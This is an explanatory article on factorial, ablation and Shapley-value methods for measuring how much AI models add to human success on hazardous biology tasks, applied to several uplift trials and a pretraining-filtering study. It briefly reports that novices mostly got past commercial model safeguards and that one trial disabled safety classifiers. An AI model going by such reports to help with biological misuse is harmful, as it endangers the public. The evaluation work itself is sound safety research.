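# Factorial and ablation designs for separating an AI model's contribution from its tools

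## Arms, interactions and Shapley shares: the basic tools

Factorial and ablation designs are ways of setting up an experiment to find out what each part of a system contributes to a result. Medical researchers use factorial designs to test two treatments in a single trial. Evaluators of artificial intelligence now use such designs on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. People rarely use such a model by itself. They have a web browser open, and they may also have software that runs the code the model writes, or consult a second model. Companies and governments that worry about misuse test whether a model helps people carry out hazardous tasks, such as growing a dangerous virus or breaking into a computer network. When someone succeeds in such a test, the result reflects everything they used, and the evaluators want to know how much the model contributed.

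The model under test is the AI model whose contribution a study aims to measure. A component is anything the experimenters can switch or swap, such as the model under test, web search, code execution, another model, or a module of the scaffold. The scaffold, often called a "harness", is the software around a model that gives it tools, builds its context and determines when the run ends.

### A contribution needs a stated comparison

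An arm is a group of people, or a set of runs, that gets a fixed set of components. The baseline is the arm or set of tools against which experimenters measure a gain. Uplift is the gain in success that AI access causes relative to a stated baseline, and it can be zero or negative.

Not everyone uses the word that way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI, lists competing meanings. RAND, an American research institute, counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK AI Safety Institute reserves the term for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm, and OpenAI has used it for differences between successive versions of a model. The guidelines avoid the word because it presupposes improvement. Under the guidelines, researchers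 should state a finding's population and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the period and the counterfactual, meaning what people would have had otherwise. A claim that can't be stated this way usually goes beyond what the study supports.

The counterfactual is the hard part to define. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological misuse, the control group in these studies usually has basic internet access but no AI, and experimenters still have many choices to make about that group. Each choice changes the measured effect.

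In a hypothetical example, people attempt a hazardous task with any combination of the model under test (M), web search (S) and code execution (C). The three components give eight possible arms, and the table shows the percentage of people who succeed in each.

| What people have | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 10 |
| M | 20 |
| S | 20 |
| C | 10 |
| M and S | 50 |
| M and C | 30 |
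| S and C | 20 |
| M, S and C | 70 |

A two-arm trial compares only two rows, so the measured uplift from the model depends on which tools both groups have. It is 10 points with no tools, 30 with search (50 against 20), and 50 with search and code execution (70 against 20). All three results could come from perfectly randomized trials of the same model and tools. Even with perfect randomization, careless researchers might give one group a chatbot with built-in search and the other group nothing, then report the 40-point difference as the effect of "AI". The guidelines call this kind of mistake construct confounding and give the example of a treatment group that gets AI together with special training.

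### Adding, removing and averaging

The addition effect of a component is the gain from adding it to the bare baseline. For the model, that is 20 − 10 = 10 points. In an ablation, experimenters remove one component, usually from the full system, and measure the loss, which is called the removal effect. For the model, that is 70 − 20 = 50 points. Both figures are accurate, so someone could make the model look harmless by reporting only the first or dangerous by reporting only the second.

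Neither the addition effects nor the removal effects are shares of the total gain. The three components together raise success from 10 to 70 percent, a gain of 60 points. The addition effects, measured with each component on its own, are 10 points for the model, 10 for search and 0 for code execution. They sum to 20, a third of the gain. The removal effects, measured by ablation, are 50, 40 and 20, which sum to 110, nearly twice the gain.

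A factorial design avoids the choice between the two ends by running the combinations of two or more components, so that each component appears with and without the others. The eight rows above form a full factorial design for three components. From it an evaluator can compute the main effect, a component's average effect over all settings of the other components. Write $v(T)$ for the success rate in the arm with the set of components $T$. The main effect of the model is then

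$$\text{ME}_M = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(v(M)-v(\varnothing)) + (v(MS)-v(S)) + (v(MC)-v(C)) + (v(MSC)-v(SC))\big],$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for the arm with none of the three. The four differences are 10, 30, 20 and 50, and their average is 27.5 points.

Factorial layouts became popular in medicine mainly because they are cheap. Every patient in a two-by-two trial helps to answer the question about drug A and the question about drug B. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, cite a review of 44 such trials with yes-or-no outcomes: 82 percent of them used the design chiefly for this saving, and only 18 percent chiefly to learn how the two treatments affect each other. The saving depends on the treatments acting independently. Where they do not, Walter and Belo warn, the averaged comparison can mislead, and even a small dependence can bias it substantially.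 The invented example has a large one. Someone with no other tools gains 10 points from the model, someone with all of them gains 50, and no one in any arm gains 27.5. (A related summary, the variance share, gives the part of the spread in scores that goes with one factor such as the model or the scaffold, and it averages over the same differences.)

### Interactions

An interaction is the amount by which one component's effect changes when another is present. The model adds 10 points without search and 30 points with it, so the interaction between model and search is 20 points. Written out over the four arms that lack code execution, it is

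$$I_{MS} = v(MS) - v(M) - v(S) + v(\varnothing) = 50 - 20 - 20 + 10 = 20.$$

The formula is symmetrical, so search also adds 20 points more when the model is present than when it is absent. The four numbers fit equally well whether the model "unlocked" search or search unlocked the model, so any rule that credits the 20 points to one of them relies on an assumption from outside the data.

With a third component the interaction can itself change. Among people who have code execution, the interaction between model and search is 70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30 points. The extra 10 points appear only when all three components are present. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend of the three-member group, after the economist John Harsanyi, and "three-way surplus" is a plainer name for it:

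$$\Delta_{MSC} = v(MSC) - v(MS) - v(MC) - v(SC) + v(M) + v(S) + v(C) - v(\varnothing) = 10.$$

The signs alternate with the size of the group, and this pattern holds for any number of components. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) gives a general version and proves its properties. One property is the recursion just used, in which the surplus of a larger group equals the surplus of the smaller group with the added component present, minus the same surplus with that component absent (here, 30 − 20).

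Of the total gain of 60 points, the model alone accounts for 10 and search alone for 10. The surplus is 20 for model and search together, 10 for model and code execution, zero for search and code execution, and 10 for all three. This breakdown explains why neither the addition effects nor the removal effects sum to 60. An addition effect leaves out every shared surplus, so the addition effects sum to only 20. A removal effect includes the whole of every surplus the component takes part in, because removing the component removes them all. The total of the removal effects therefore counts each pair's surplus twice and the trio's surplus three times, giving 20 + 2 × 30 + 3 × 10 = 110.

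### Shapley shares

If the shared surpluses have to be divided, someone must pick a rule. The best known comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth when the group forms at random. Put the components in a random order, add them one at a time, and record how much success rises when the model arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over every order in which the components could be added. For $n$ components,

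$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of components that come before $i$ in that order. Three components have six orders. The model comes first in two of them and adds 10 each time. It comes second after search once and adds 30, and second after code execution once and adds 20. In the last two orders it comes third and adds 50. The sum is 170, and a sixth of that is 28.3 points.

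| Component | Addition effect | Removal effect | Main effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (M) | 10 | 50 | 27.5 | 28.3 |
| Search (S) | 10 | 40 | 22.5 | 23.3 |
| Code execution (C) | 0 | 20 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| Sum | 20 | 110 | 57.5 | 60 |

*Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (Czarnecki, Korniak and colleagues, 2025) sets out the four axioms that characterize the Shapley value. Efficiency means that the shares, before rounding, add up exactly to the total gain. Under the null-player axiom, a component that changes nothing in any combination gets nothing. This does not apply to code execution, which adds nothing alone but 10 points beside the model. Symmetry gives equal shares to two components that make the same difference wherever they appear. Additivity means that if evaluators sum the results of two tasks, a component's share of the sum is the sum of its shares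 in each task. The formula assumes that an empty group is worth zero, so evaluators have to subtract the baseline of 10 before they report shares.

Czarnecki and colleagues also give an equivalent form that is easiest to grasp, in which the Shapley value divides each surplus equally among the components that produce it. The model gets its own 10, half of the 20 it makes with search, half of the 10 it makes with code execution, and a third of the trio's 10, which is 10 + 10 + 5 + 3.3 = 28.3. The model's main effect is the same sum with a quarter of the trio's surplus instead of a third. The two figures are therefore close here and equal when there are only two components, and the three main effects add up to 2.5 points less than the total.

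Dividing each surplus equally is a convention. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describes a family of rules, the Harsanyi set, in which the members can split each surplus in any proportions as long as no share is negative and the shares add up to the whole surplus. Every rule in that family is efficient. In the example, the rule that favors the model most gives it all of every surplus it is part of, for a total of 50, and the rule that favors it least gives it only what it earns alone, 10. These totals are the removal effect and the addition effect, respectively. Any value between them is open to argument unless we add the symmetry axiom, which requires equal division.

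The Shapley value's symmetry makes sense when partners split a profit, but evaluators usually aren't dividing anything. A government that wants to know what will change if a company releases a model should focus on people who already have search, because nearly everyone does. For them, the model adds 30 or 50 points, depending on whether they can also run code. The Shapley value also gives weight to arms in which people have no search. It is suited to describing the makeup of a joint result without favoring any component, and reporting 28.3 as "the risk the model adds" confuses that description with the effect of releasing the model.

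Still, the Shapley value captures contributions that single comparisons miss. Shapley's own illustration uses gloves. One trader has a right glove, another has a left glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. Each glove alone is worth nothing, removing either one loses the whole dollar, and the Shapley value gives each trader 50 cents. With two right gloves and one left, each right glove has an addition effect of zero because it is worth nothing alone, and a removal effect of zero because the other can replace it. Yet the Shapley value gives each holder of a right glove about 17 cents and the holder of the left one about 67. Similarly, removing either of two interchangeable AI models from an agent would change nothing, so an evaluator who tested one model at a time would conclude that neither matters.

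Some experimental evidence supports using the Shapley rule to rank components. *SkillShapley* (2026) divided the written skills that an AI agent follows into blocks and scored each block by its exact Shapley value, by its effect on its own, by the loss from leaving it out, and by other methods. It then deleted blocks from the top of each ranking, and performance fell fastest under the Shapley ranking. The test covered three skills short enough to run every combination of blocks. Because it only deletes blocks, it checks their order much more than the size of any share.

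The number of arms doubles with each component, so five components need 32 arms. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) runs all 32, while *AgentSHAP* (2025) estimates the shares of an agent's tools by sampling. Skipping arms risks aliasing, in which one estimate mixes two effects because some combinations were missing. Randomness causes a second problem, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. *llmSHAP* (2025), a study of which parts of a prompt matter, explains that some of Shapley's axioms can fail when the output changes on every draw. If an evaluator measures the arm with search twice, gets 18 percent and then 22 percent, and uses a different figure for each component's sum, the shares need not add up. Storing one result per arm and reusing it fixes the addition, but a useless component will still get a small share from noise.

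### The sign of an interaction depends on the scale

All the figures so far are differences in percentage points. Evaluators could just as well use ratios and report, for example, that a model doubles the success rate. Switching from differences to ratios can reverse a conclusion about interaction.

Suppose that a different model lifts success from 5 to 10 percent among people without search and from 20 to 30 percent among people with it. By difference, the model adds 5 points without search and 10 points with it, so the two reinforce each other. By ratio, the model multiplies success by 2 without search and by 1.5 with it, so they weaken each other. Walter and Belo give the formulas for the separate scales. Let $p_{11}$ be the success rate with both components, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ the rates with the model only and with search only, and $p_{00}$ the rate with neither. Then

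$$\text{by difference: } p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00} = 30-10-20+5 = 5,$$

$$\text{by ratio: } \frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}} = \frac{30 \times 5}{10 \times 20} = 0.75.$$

No interaction means 0 on the additive scale and 1 on the ratio scale. The two scales give different answers because they imply different success rates for people with both components, 25 percent if the gains add and 40 percent if they multiply. The observed rate of 30 percent is above the first and below the second. A third scale, which compares the odds of success, implies a rate of about 35 percent, so the observed rate is lower than expected on that scale, as it is on the ratio scale.

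A result of "no interaction" also depends on the scale. In a worked example in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, a treatment raises an outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in another. The difference is 5 in both groups, but the ratio is 2 in the first and 1.33 in the second. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of each must vary with the other on at least one scale, so a report of independence means little unless it names the scale. The exception is a reversal, where a component helps one group and harms another. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, notes that the direction of the effects does not then depend on the scale.

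The difference scale is better suited to misuse because it counts people. In the second example, the model produces 50 extra successes per 1,000 people without search and 100 with it, whatever the ratios. Epidemiologists have reached a similar view about disease, and *Bayesian estimation of the measurement of interactions in epidemiological studies* cites Kenneth Rothman and others in favor of the difference scale. The ratio scale is more natural for questions about mechanism, and *Annual Research Review* defends it where causes act at successive stages. Suppose a task has two steps and people must pass both. The model doubles the chance of passing the first step, and search quadruples the chance of passing the second. Success then rises from 5 percent to 10 with the model, 20 with search and 40 with both. The interaction is 15 points on the difference scale, although neither the model nor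 search makes the other more effective. A positive interaction on that scale therefore shows that the combination is more dangerous than the sum of its parts, but not that the model uses search well.

In the eight-arm example, the model and search reinforce each other on both scales. On the ratio scale, the model multiplies success by 2 on its own and by 2.5 alongside search.

### How many people it takes

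Interactions are also much harder to measure than main effects. *Principles and Guidelines* puts the required sample at about four times as large. In a two-by-two design, the main effect is the average of two differences between arms, which cancels some of the noise, while the interaction is one difference minus the other, which adds to it. The interaction's standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is therefore twice as large, and halving it takes four times as many people. This assumes the interaction is as big as the main effect; an interaction half as big takes sixteen times as many.

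With 50 people in each of the eight arms, 400 in all, the model's main effect of 27.5 points has a binomial standard error of about 4 points, and the standard error of its Shapley value is about the same. The interaction between model and search, taken from the four arms without code execution, is 20 points with a standard error of about 11.5. The three-way surplus is 10 points with a standard error of about 16, so its estimate would often be negative in a trial of this size. A good-sized trial can estimate the averages with useful precision, but mostly not the surpluses that explain them.

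One response is to give up on formal tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a protocol on volunteers, concludes that statistical power is the wrong goal for uplift studies because conditions vary too much, and that studies should instead describe how AI changes what people do. That may well be right for a first look at a new kind of task, but it leaves little room for attribution, since a share of 28.3 points is meaningful only if the eight numbers used to calculate it are fairly reliable.

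### Switching a model off and swapping it

The example includes arms without the model because people can attempt the task without it. A person without the chatbot still has training, patience and perhaps a search engine, and 10 percent of people in the example succeed with none of the three components. In the laboratory study just mentioned, volunteers without AI mostly completed the protocol. A baseline that high leaves a model little room to help.

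Switching the model off completely is hard in practice. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that search engines now have AI built in and that people in a control group can use commercial AI tools at home after a session. If they use either, the "search" arm includes some help from a model, and the measured uplift shrinks.

In an autonomous agent, by contrast, the model works through a task by itself while the scaffold passes its requests to tools and returns the results. Without the model, nothing decides what to search for or which code to run, so every arm without M scores zero. If the other four arms keep their scores from the example (20, 50, 30 and 70), the removal effect of the model becomes 70 points, the entire score. The same would be true of any model, good or bad. The model's Shapley value is now 43.3 of 70, which mostly reflects that the agent can do nothing without a model. Shapley's 1967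 paper has a case with the same structure, in which peasants' labor is worth nothing without a landlord's field.

In a study of agents, evaluators replace the model under test with another model, keep the scaffold and tools the same, and compare the results. Suppose the model under test succeeds 70 percent of the time. If an older model in the same scaffold, with search and code execution, succeeds 45 percent of the time, the model under test contributes 25 points. Against a close rival that scores 65 percent, it contributes 5. This swap measures the difference between two models, so the result depends on the choice of replacement, just as the result of a study of people depends on the choice of baseline. For a decision about release, the most useful replacement is often the best model that anyone can already get, since a would-be attacker would otherwise use that one. A study of people can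 include both a group with no model and groups with different models.

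## Two human trials that compare several models with none

Two trials from February 2026 compared novices with and without AI access on biology tasks relevant to misuse, one in a laboratory and the other at a computer. Neither trial gave different models to different groups. Everyone in the AI arm got models from several companies and used whichever they liked. AI access made no detectable difference to the main outcome in the laboratory trial, but it raised accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent in the computer trial.

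### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to an internet arm and 77 to an AI arm. Each participant worked alone on five tasks, using safe materials, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together the tasks model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants got goals but no protocols, and the staff who scored their samples did not know which arm the samples came from. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that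 doesn't cause disease.

Participants in both arms could use search engines, video sites, research databases and online textbooks, and could read forums such as Reddit but not post there. The organizers blocked email, chat rooms and messaging apps so that nobody could get live help from another person. In the internet arm they also blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries above search results.

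The AI arm had the same internet access plus current models supplied by three companies. At the start these were Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, the Gemini 2.5 family from Google, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. The organizers added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. They ran the models without safety classifiers, the filters that stop a service from answering dangerous requests, and blocked other companies' models to keep the strength of the treatment consistent. All participants took the same four-hour course on using language models before random assignment, so the course can't explain a difference between the arms.

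Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large drop in success to a rate more than two and a half times as high. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size expecting 18.8 percent to succeed without models and 40.4 percent with them. They calculate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

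More people succeeded at single tasks. The rates in the table come from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's own summary of the trial.

| Task | Internet (%) | Internet and models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78 | 82 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55 | 69 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18 | 16 |
| Virus production (core) | 12 | 18 |
| RNA measurement (extension) | 7 | 10 |

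After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. It estimates that AI access multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval (a range that holds the true value with 95 percent probability if the statistical model is right) from 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI arm had a higher completion rate on all but the final step of DNA assembly. AI access seems to have helped modestly, but the estimate of 1.42 comes from an unplanned analysis and its interval includes 1, which means no effect. Participants also chose which tasks to attempt and when, and they could start on virus production only after succeeding with cells, so results on single tasks partly reflect those choices.

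### Which contrasts the laboratory trial identifies

A contrast is identified when the experimenters ran the arms needed to estimate it. Let M stand for the whole collection of models and S for the web as the trial allowed it. Active Site ran S and MS, so we can estimate $v(MS)-v(S)$, which is what these models together add for a novice who already has the web. The difference is −1.4 points for the core tasks and 13.6 points for cell culture.

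Nobody ran M without the web, or an arm with neither. The addition effect on the bare baseline, the interaction between models and search, and the Shapley value are all out of reach. For cell culture, the models' Shapley value is

$$\phi_M = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(M)-v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(13.6).$$

Suppose novices with neither tool would never succeed. The models' share is then 36.8 points if novices with models only would succeed 60 percent of the time, and 16.8 points if they would succeed 20 percent of the time. The trial's results are consistent with both cases.

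The bigger gap is that the trial doesn't separate the effects of the individual models within M. Logs show that OpenAI's models produced 41.7 percent of the text generated in the AI arm, Gemini 32.6 percent and Claude 25.7 percent, but these shares don't measure how much each contributed to the effect. Participants picked the models themselves, perhaps turning to one because another had just failed them, and a single correct answer can matter more than a long conversation. Within the AI arm, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who generated more text or uploaded more images succeeded more often at cell culture.

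The late arrival of GPT-5 doesn't help isolate the model's contribution either. Everyone in the AI arm got it on the same day, after six weeks of practice, so comparing results before and after August 7 would mix the effect of the new model with the effects of extra experience and of the tasks that opened along the way. To separate these effects, the organizers would have had to give GPT-5 to a random half of the arm.

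The result for the bundle may not put an upper limit on how well each model in it would do alone. It would for ideal users, who would know which of the three companies' models to trust and could ignore the other two. Real novices may pick a weak model or lose time when two models disagree, so the bundle could do worse than its best member would have done alone. The upper limit of 2.62 therefore applies only to novices who had these models and this much training.

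Testing models as a bundle can also hide that each one is replaceable. If any one of the three companies' models would have helped as much as all three together, each company could truthfully report that releasing its own model adds nothing when its rivals' models are already available. To measure what a release adds, a trial would compare an arm with every model except that one to an arm with every model. Active Site ran no arm that left out only one company's model, such as "every model except Claude".

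### At the computer: person, model and pair

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of tasks that need no laboratory. Six are sets of written questions: the Virology Capabilities Test, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, World Class Biology, LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many subjects besides biology. The other two, Long-Form Virology and the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, need some programming. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology.

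Ten people from backgrounds such as English, film and sociology answered the written questions over two months, alternating between the two arms so that each served as their own control. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds and Python experience did the programming tasks, typically one each, and stayed in a single arm. The control arm could use the internet but had to avoid Google's AI summaries. The AI arm also had OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, as well as Gemini Deep Research, a Google product that searches the web by itself and writes a report. Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 when it came out halfway through.

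Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But the interval is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A control accuracy of 5 percent has odds of 0.053, and multiplying those by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18 percent. That agrees with the paper's adjusted accuracies of about 5 percent and over 17 percent. Accuracy rose to about 3.6 times the control level, or by 13 percentage points. All three numbers describe the same large effect, but the 4.16 isn't directly comparable with the laboratory trial's 1.42, which is a ratio of success rates.

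Zhang and colleagues also tested models with no person involved, which Active Site could not do because a chatbot can't do physical lab work. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with the web but no model scored 0.104, the average model alone scored 0.411, and novices with models scored 0.413. Models therefore raised the novices' score by 30.9 points out of 100, while the novices added 0.2 points to the average model's score.

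If an unanswered question scores zero, the models' Shapley share is half of 41.1 plus half of 30.9, or 36 points, and the novices' share is half of 10.4 plus half of 0.2, or 5.3 points. The interaction is 41.3 − 10.4 − 41.1 = −10.2 points, so novice and model mostly duplicate each other. Together they answer about as many questions as the model alone.

On other task sets the pair did much worse than a model by itself.

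| Task set | Model alone | Novice with models | Pair minus model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.411 | 0.413 | +0.002 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 0.492 | 0.253 | −0.239 |
| LAB-Bench | 0.605 | 0.422 | −0.183 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.107 | 0.278 | +0.171 |

The scores for the pathogen test and Humanity's Last Exam are averages over models. The other two appear to be the best model's scores, since Zhang and colleagues cite them as cases in which the best model working alone scored highest. That is a harsh standard for a novice working with AI, because the novice can't know in advance which model will score best.

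When the pair scores below the model alone, removing the person raises the score, so the person's removal effect is negative. The person's Shapley value is $\tfrac{1}{2}[v(P)+v(PM)-v(M)]$, where P is the novice with the web, and it is negative when the model's lead over the pair exceeds the novice's score without the model. On the molecular biology test that lead is 23.9 points, and novices without models scored below the pair's 25.3. Unless they scored between 23.9 and 25.3, the person's share is negative and the models' share exceeds the pair's total score. A statement such as "the model contributed 80 percent" then has no sensible meaning.

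The uplift figure measures how much these novices got out of the models. On the molecular biology questions, an attacker who pasted the question into the best model and submitted its answer would have done better than they did. Uplift could therefore grow without any new model, as people learn to use the old ones. At least for tasks that a model can finish by itself, a cautious evaluator would measure what access makes possible by taking the higher of two scores, the novice's with the models or the model's alone.

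Zhang and colleagues suspect that the novices did worse because they relied on the models too little. Of the participants with models, 83.1 percent tried to verify an answer at some point and 51.9 percent expressed doubt about which model to believe. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. That explanation fits, but the novices and the models worked under different conditions. The models answered the written questions in one attempt and without the web, while the novices had the web, several models and Deep Research. The advantage of novices with models on Humanity's Last Exam may therefore come from search as much as from the person. It may also come from luck, because the task set has only 18 questions. A score of 0.278 is what five right answers out of 18 would give, with a standard error of about 0.11, and the best single model's score of 0.211 is within that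 margin. A few participants also found questions from this set posted online in full, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early.

Long-Form Virology is the one task set where models did not help. Novices alone scored 0.582 and novices with models scored 0.534, a difference that is not statistically significant. The participants had received the key research paper, which probably removed much of what a model could have added, while the models working alone had to find the literature themselves. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and scored zero for it, and a drafting error left part of one question out of the version that participants saw. These scores are therefore weak evidence of what the novices and the models each contributed.

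As in the laboratory, the trial identifies the effect of having any of these models against having none. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 33.5 percent of the messages, which again reflects what people chose. Zhang and colleagues say that adding Claude Opus 4 had no significant effect on the results, but only 11 percent of participants used it, so an effect would have been hard to detect. The trial also can't separate a model with its own search from a model without it, because participants decided for themselves when to use Deep Research, perhaps choosing it for the hardest tasks. They used it on 37.5 percent of the tasks in the AI arm.

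The two trials don't contradict each other, because they measured different outcomes. The computer-based trial measured answers, which a model can supply. The laboratory trial required participants to produce a tube of living cells by hand. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because it shows people how to do the physical steps. Manual skill was not the only obstacle, since the models often produced wrong sequences for DNA assembly, which requires choosing the right fragments and reagents. The AI arm asked for materials sooner than the internet arm but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

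### Less internet than an attacker has

An obvious objection to the laboratory trial is that Active Site's participants could not post on forums, email a professor with a cover story, join a chat group, or download an open model and train it further on biology, all of which an attacker could do. If the study is meant to show how dangerous AI access is, the argument goes, both arms should resemble the situation of someone who means harm, and a control group with only partial internet access does not.

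A controlled comparison has to hold some conditions fixed. Both arms had the same restrictions, so the restrictions can't produce a difference between them. Live help from other people would have been very hard to hold constant, because one participant might find a patient virologist and another might find nobody. People on forums may also paste in answers from a chatbot, which would give the control arm AI help.

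The reply shows that the comparison is fair, but not that the result carries over to an attacker. That depends on how the models interact with the missing tools. Attackers who can ask strangers for help would gain less from models than the participants did if a helpful stranger can do what a chatbot does, and more if the stranger's advice makes sense only after a chatbot has explained the basics. Active Site allowed no live help in either arm, and the size of this interaction is unknown. A better design would give both arms everything else an attacker could realistically use and give only one of them the models. This would still isolate the effect of the models, though with more noise and a greater risk that people in the other arm would use AI anyway. Even in the restricted trial, four of the 76 people in the internet arm admitted that they had occasionally used AI tools, though excluding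 them did not change the conclusions.

The restrictions do not all affect the results in the same direction. Active Site switched the safety classifiers off, which gave its AI arm more than a customer would normally get. Zhang and colleagues kept the commercial models' safeguards on, and 89.6 percent of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them. That figure depends on what people happened to write in their notes, but it suggests that the safeguards were not much of a barrier for novices working on test questions in mid-2025.

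### One model per arm

The direct way to measure one model's contribution is to give it its own arm. The very small Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, compared five people who had OpenAI's o1 and the internet with five who had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed the three-day protocol on their first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would still occur about one time in four. The researchers encouraged the o1 group to use its "deep research" mode, so the trial compared o1 plus a web-searching scaffold with no model.

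During preparations, the team first gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak, and it frequently told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to go away with ChatGPT's o1 and deep research. This comparison was informal and not randomized, but it is a good reason to doubt that "AI access" is a single treatment.

RAND had already used a layout that separates models in its 2024 red-team study. Teams playing attackers planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. These three arms let evaluators estimate each model's effect against no model and the difference between the two models. RAND found no statistically significant difference between the plans that teams made with a model and without one. The models are long out of date, and only the layout is still of interest.

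AI companies have mostly tested one model at a time. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic ran separate trials with novices for Claude 3.7 and then Claude 4, on the acquisition stage of a bioweapons plan, and the gains it measured helped persuade the company to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Separate trials are a poor way to compare two models. If the uplift is larger in the later trial, the new model may be better, but the company may also have recruited more able people or written an easier task. Including the older model as a third arm in the later trial removes this doubt, because the same pool of recruits attempts the same task at the same time. The difference between the two AI arms is then the effect of replacing the older model with the newer one, which is close to what a company needs to know before making that change.

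Such arms are probably rare because they require so many people. Active Site needed about 75 people per arm for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 18.8 to 40.4 percent. If an older model gave half that gain, lifting success to 29.6 percent, the standard formula gives about 330 people per arm for the same chance of telling the two models apart. A trial with both models and a control group would then need nearly a thousand people. At the low rates Active Site found, detecting even a doubling of success over no model, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, would take about 350 people per arm.

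Testing models without people costs much less than a human trial, but it is risky to rank models that way and run the human trial with only the winner. In the molecular biology test, one model scored 0.492 alone, but novices using a set of models that included it scored only 0.253. Much therefore depends on how well a model explains its answer to someone who can't check it, and the model that scores highest alone may not be the best at that.

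## Search on and off: knowledge in the model or on the web

Participants in both trials had web access in every arm, so neither trial could show how much of the models' help a good search would have supplied anyway. If a model knows a fact that the user can also find on the web, the two sources can substitute for each other, so having both is worth little more than having either one and their interaction is negative. To measure this, researchers have to train a second model that never learned the fact, because they can't switch off what a model learned in training the way they can switch off a browser.

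### A model that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and the University of Oxford trained such models. They built several small language models from scratch, identical in size and settings, and trained each on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of words) of text. They removed nothing from the unfiltered model's text. For the filtered models, they first removed documents that contained two or more terms from a list of about 6,000 typical of hazardous biology. This strong filter cut 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version was identical in that stage, but in the short final stage it kept flagged documents that a second program classified as harmless.

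The team then tested the models closed-book, with nothing to consult, on WMDP-Bio. This public multiple-choice test covers harmless facts that serve as a proxy for knowledge a bioweapons maker would need. Guessing scores 25 percent.

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Each answer rated alone (%) | General tests, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
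| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |

There are two biology columns because models can use tricks to score well on multiple-choice tests. On the full benchmark, always picking the longest answer scores 46 percent. For the first column, the team dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, a model rates how likely each answer is without seeing the options side by side, and the top-rated answer counts as its choice. The filtered models fall to chance in the second column, which suggests that some of their remaining lead over chance in the first is exam technique.

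A filter could also lower scores by removing practice at answering exam questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points and the gap between them stayed the same. Together with the flat scores on general tests, this is good evidence that the filter removed only knowledge of the filtered biology.

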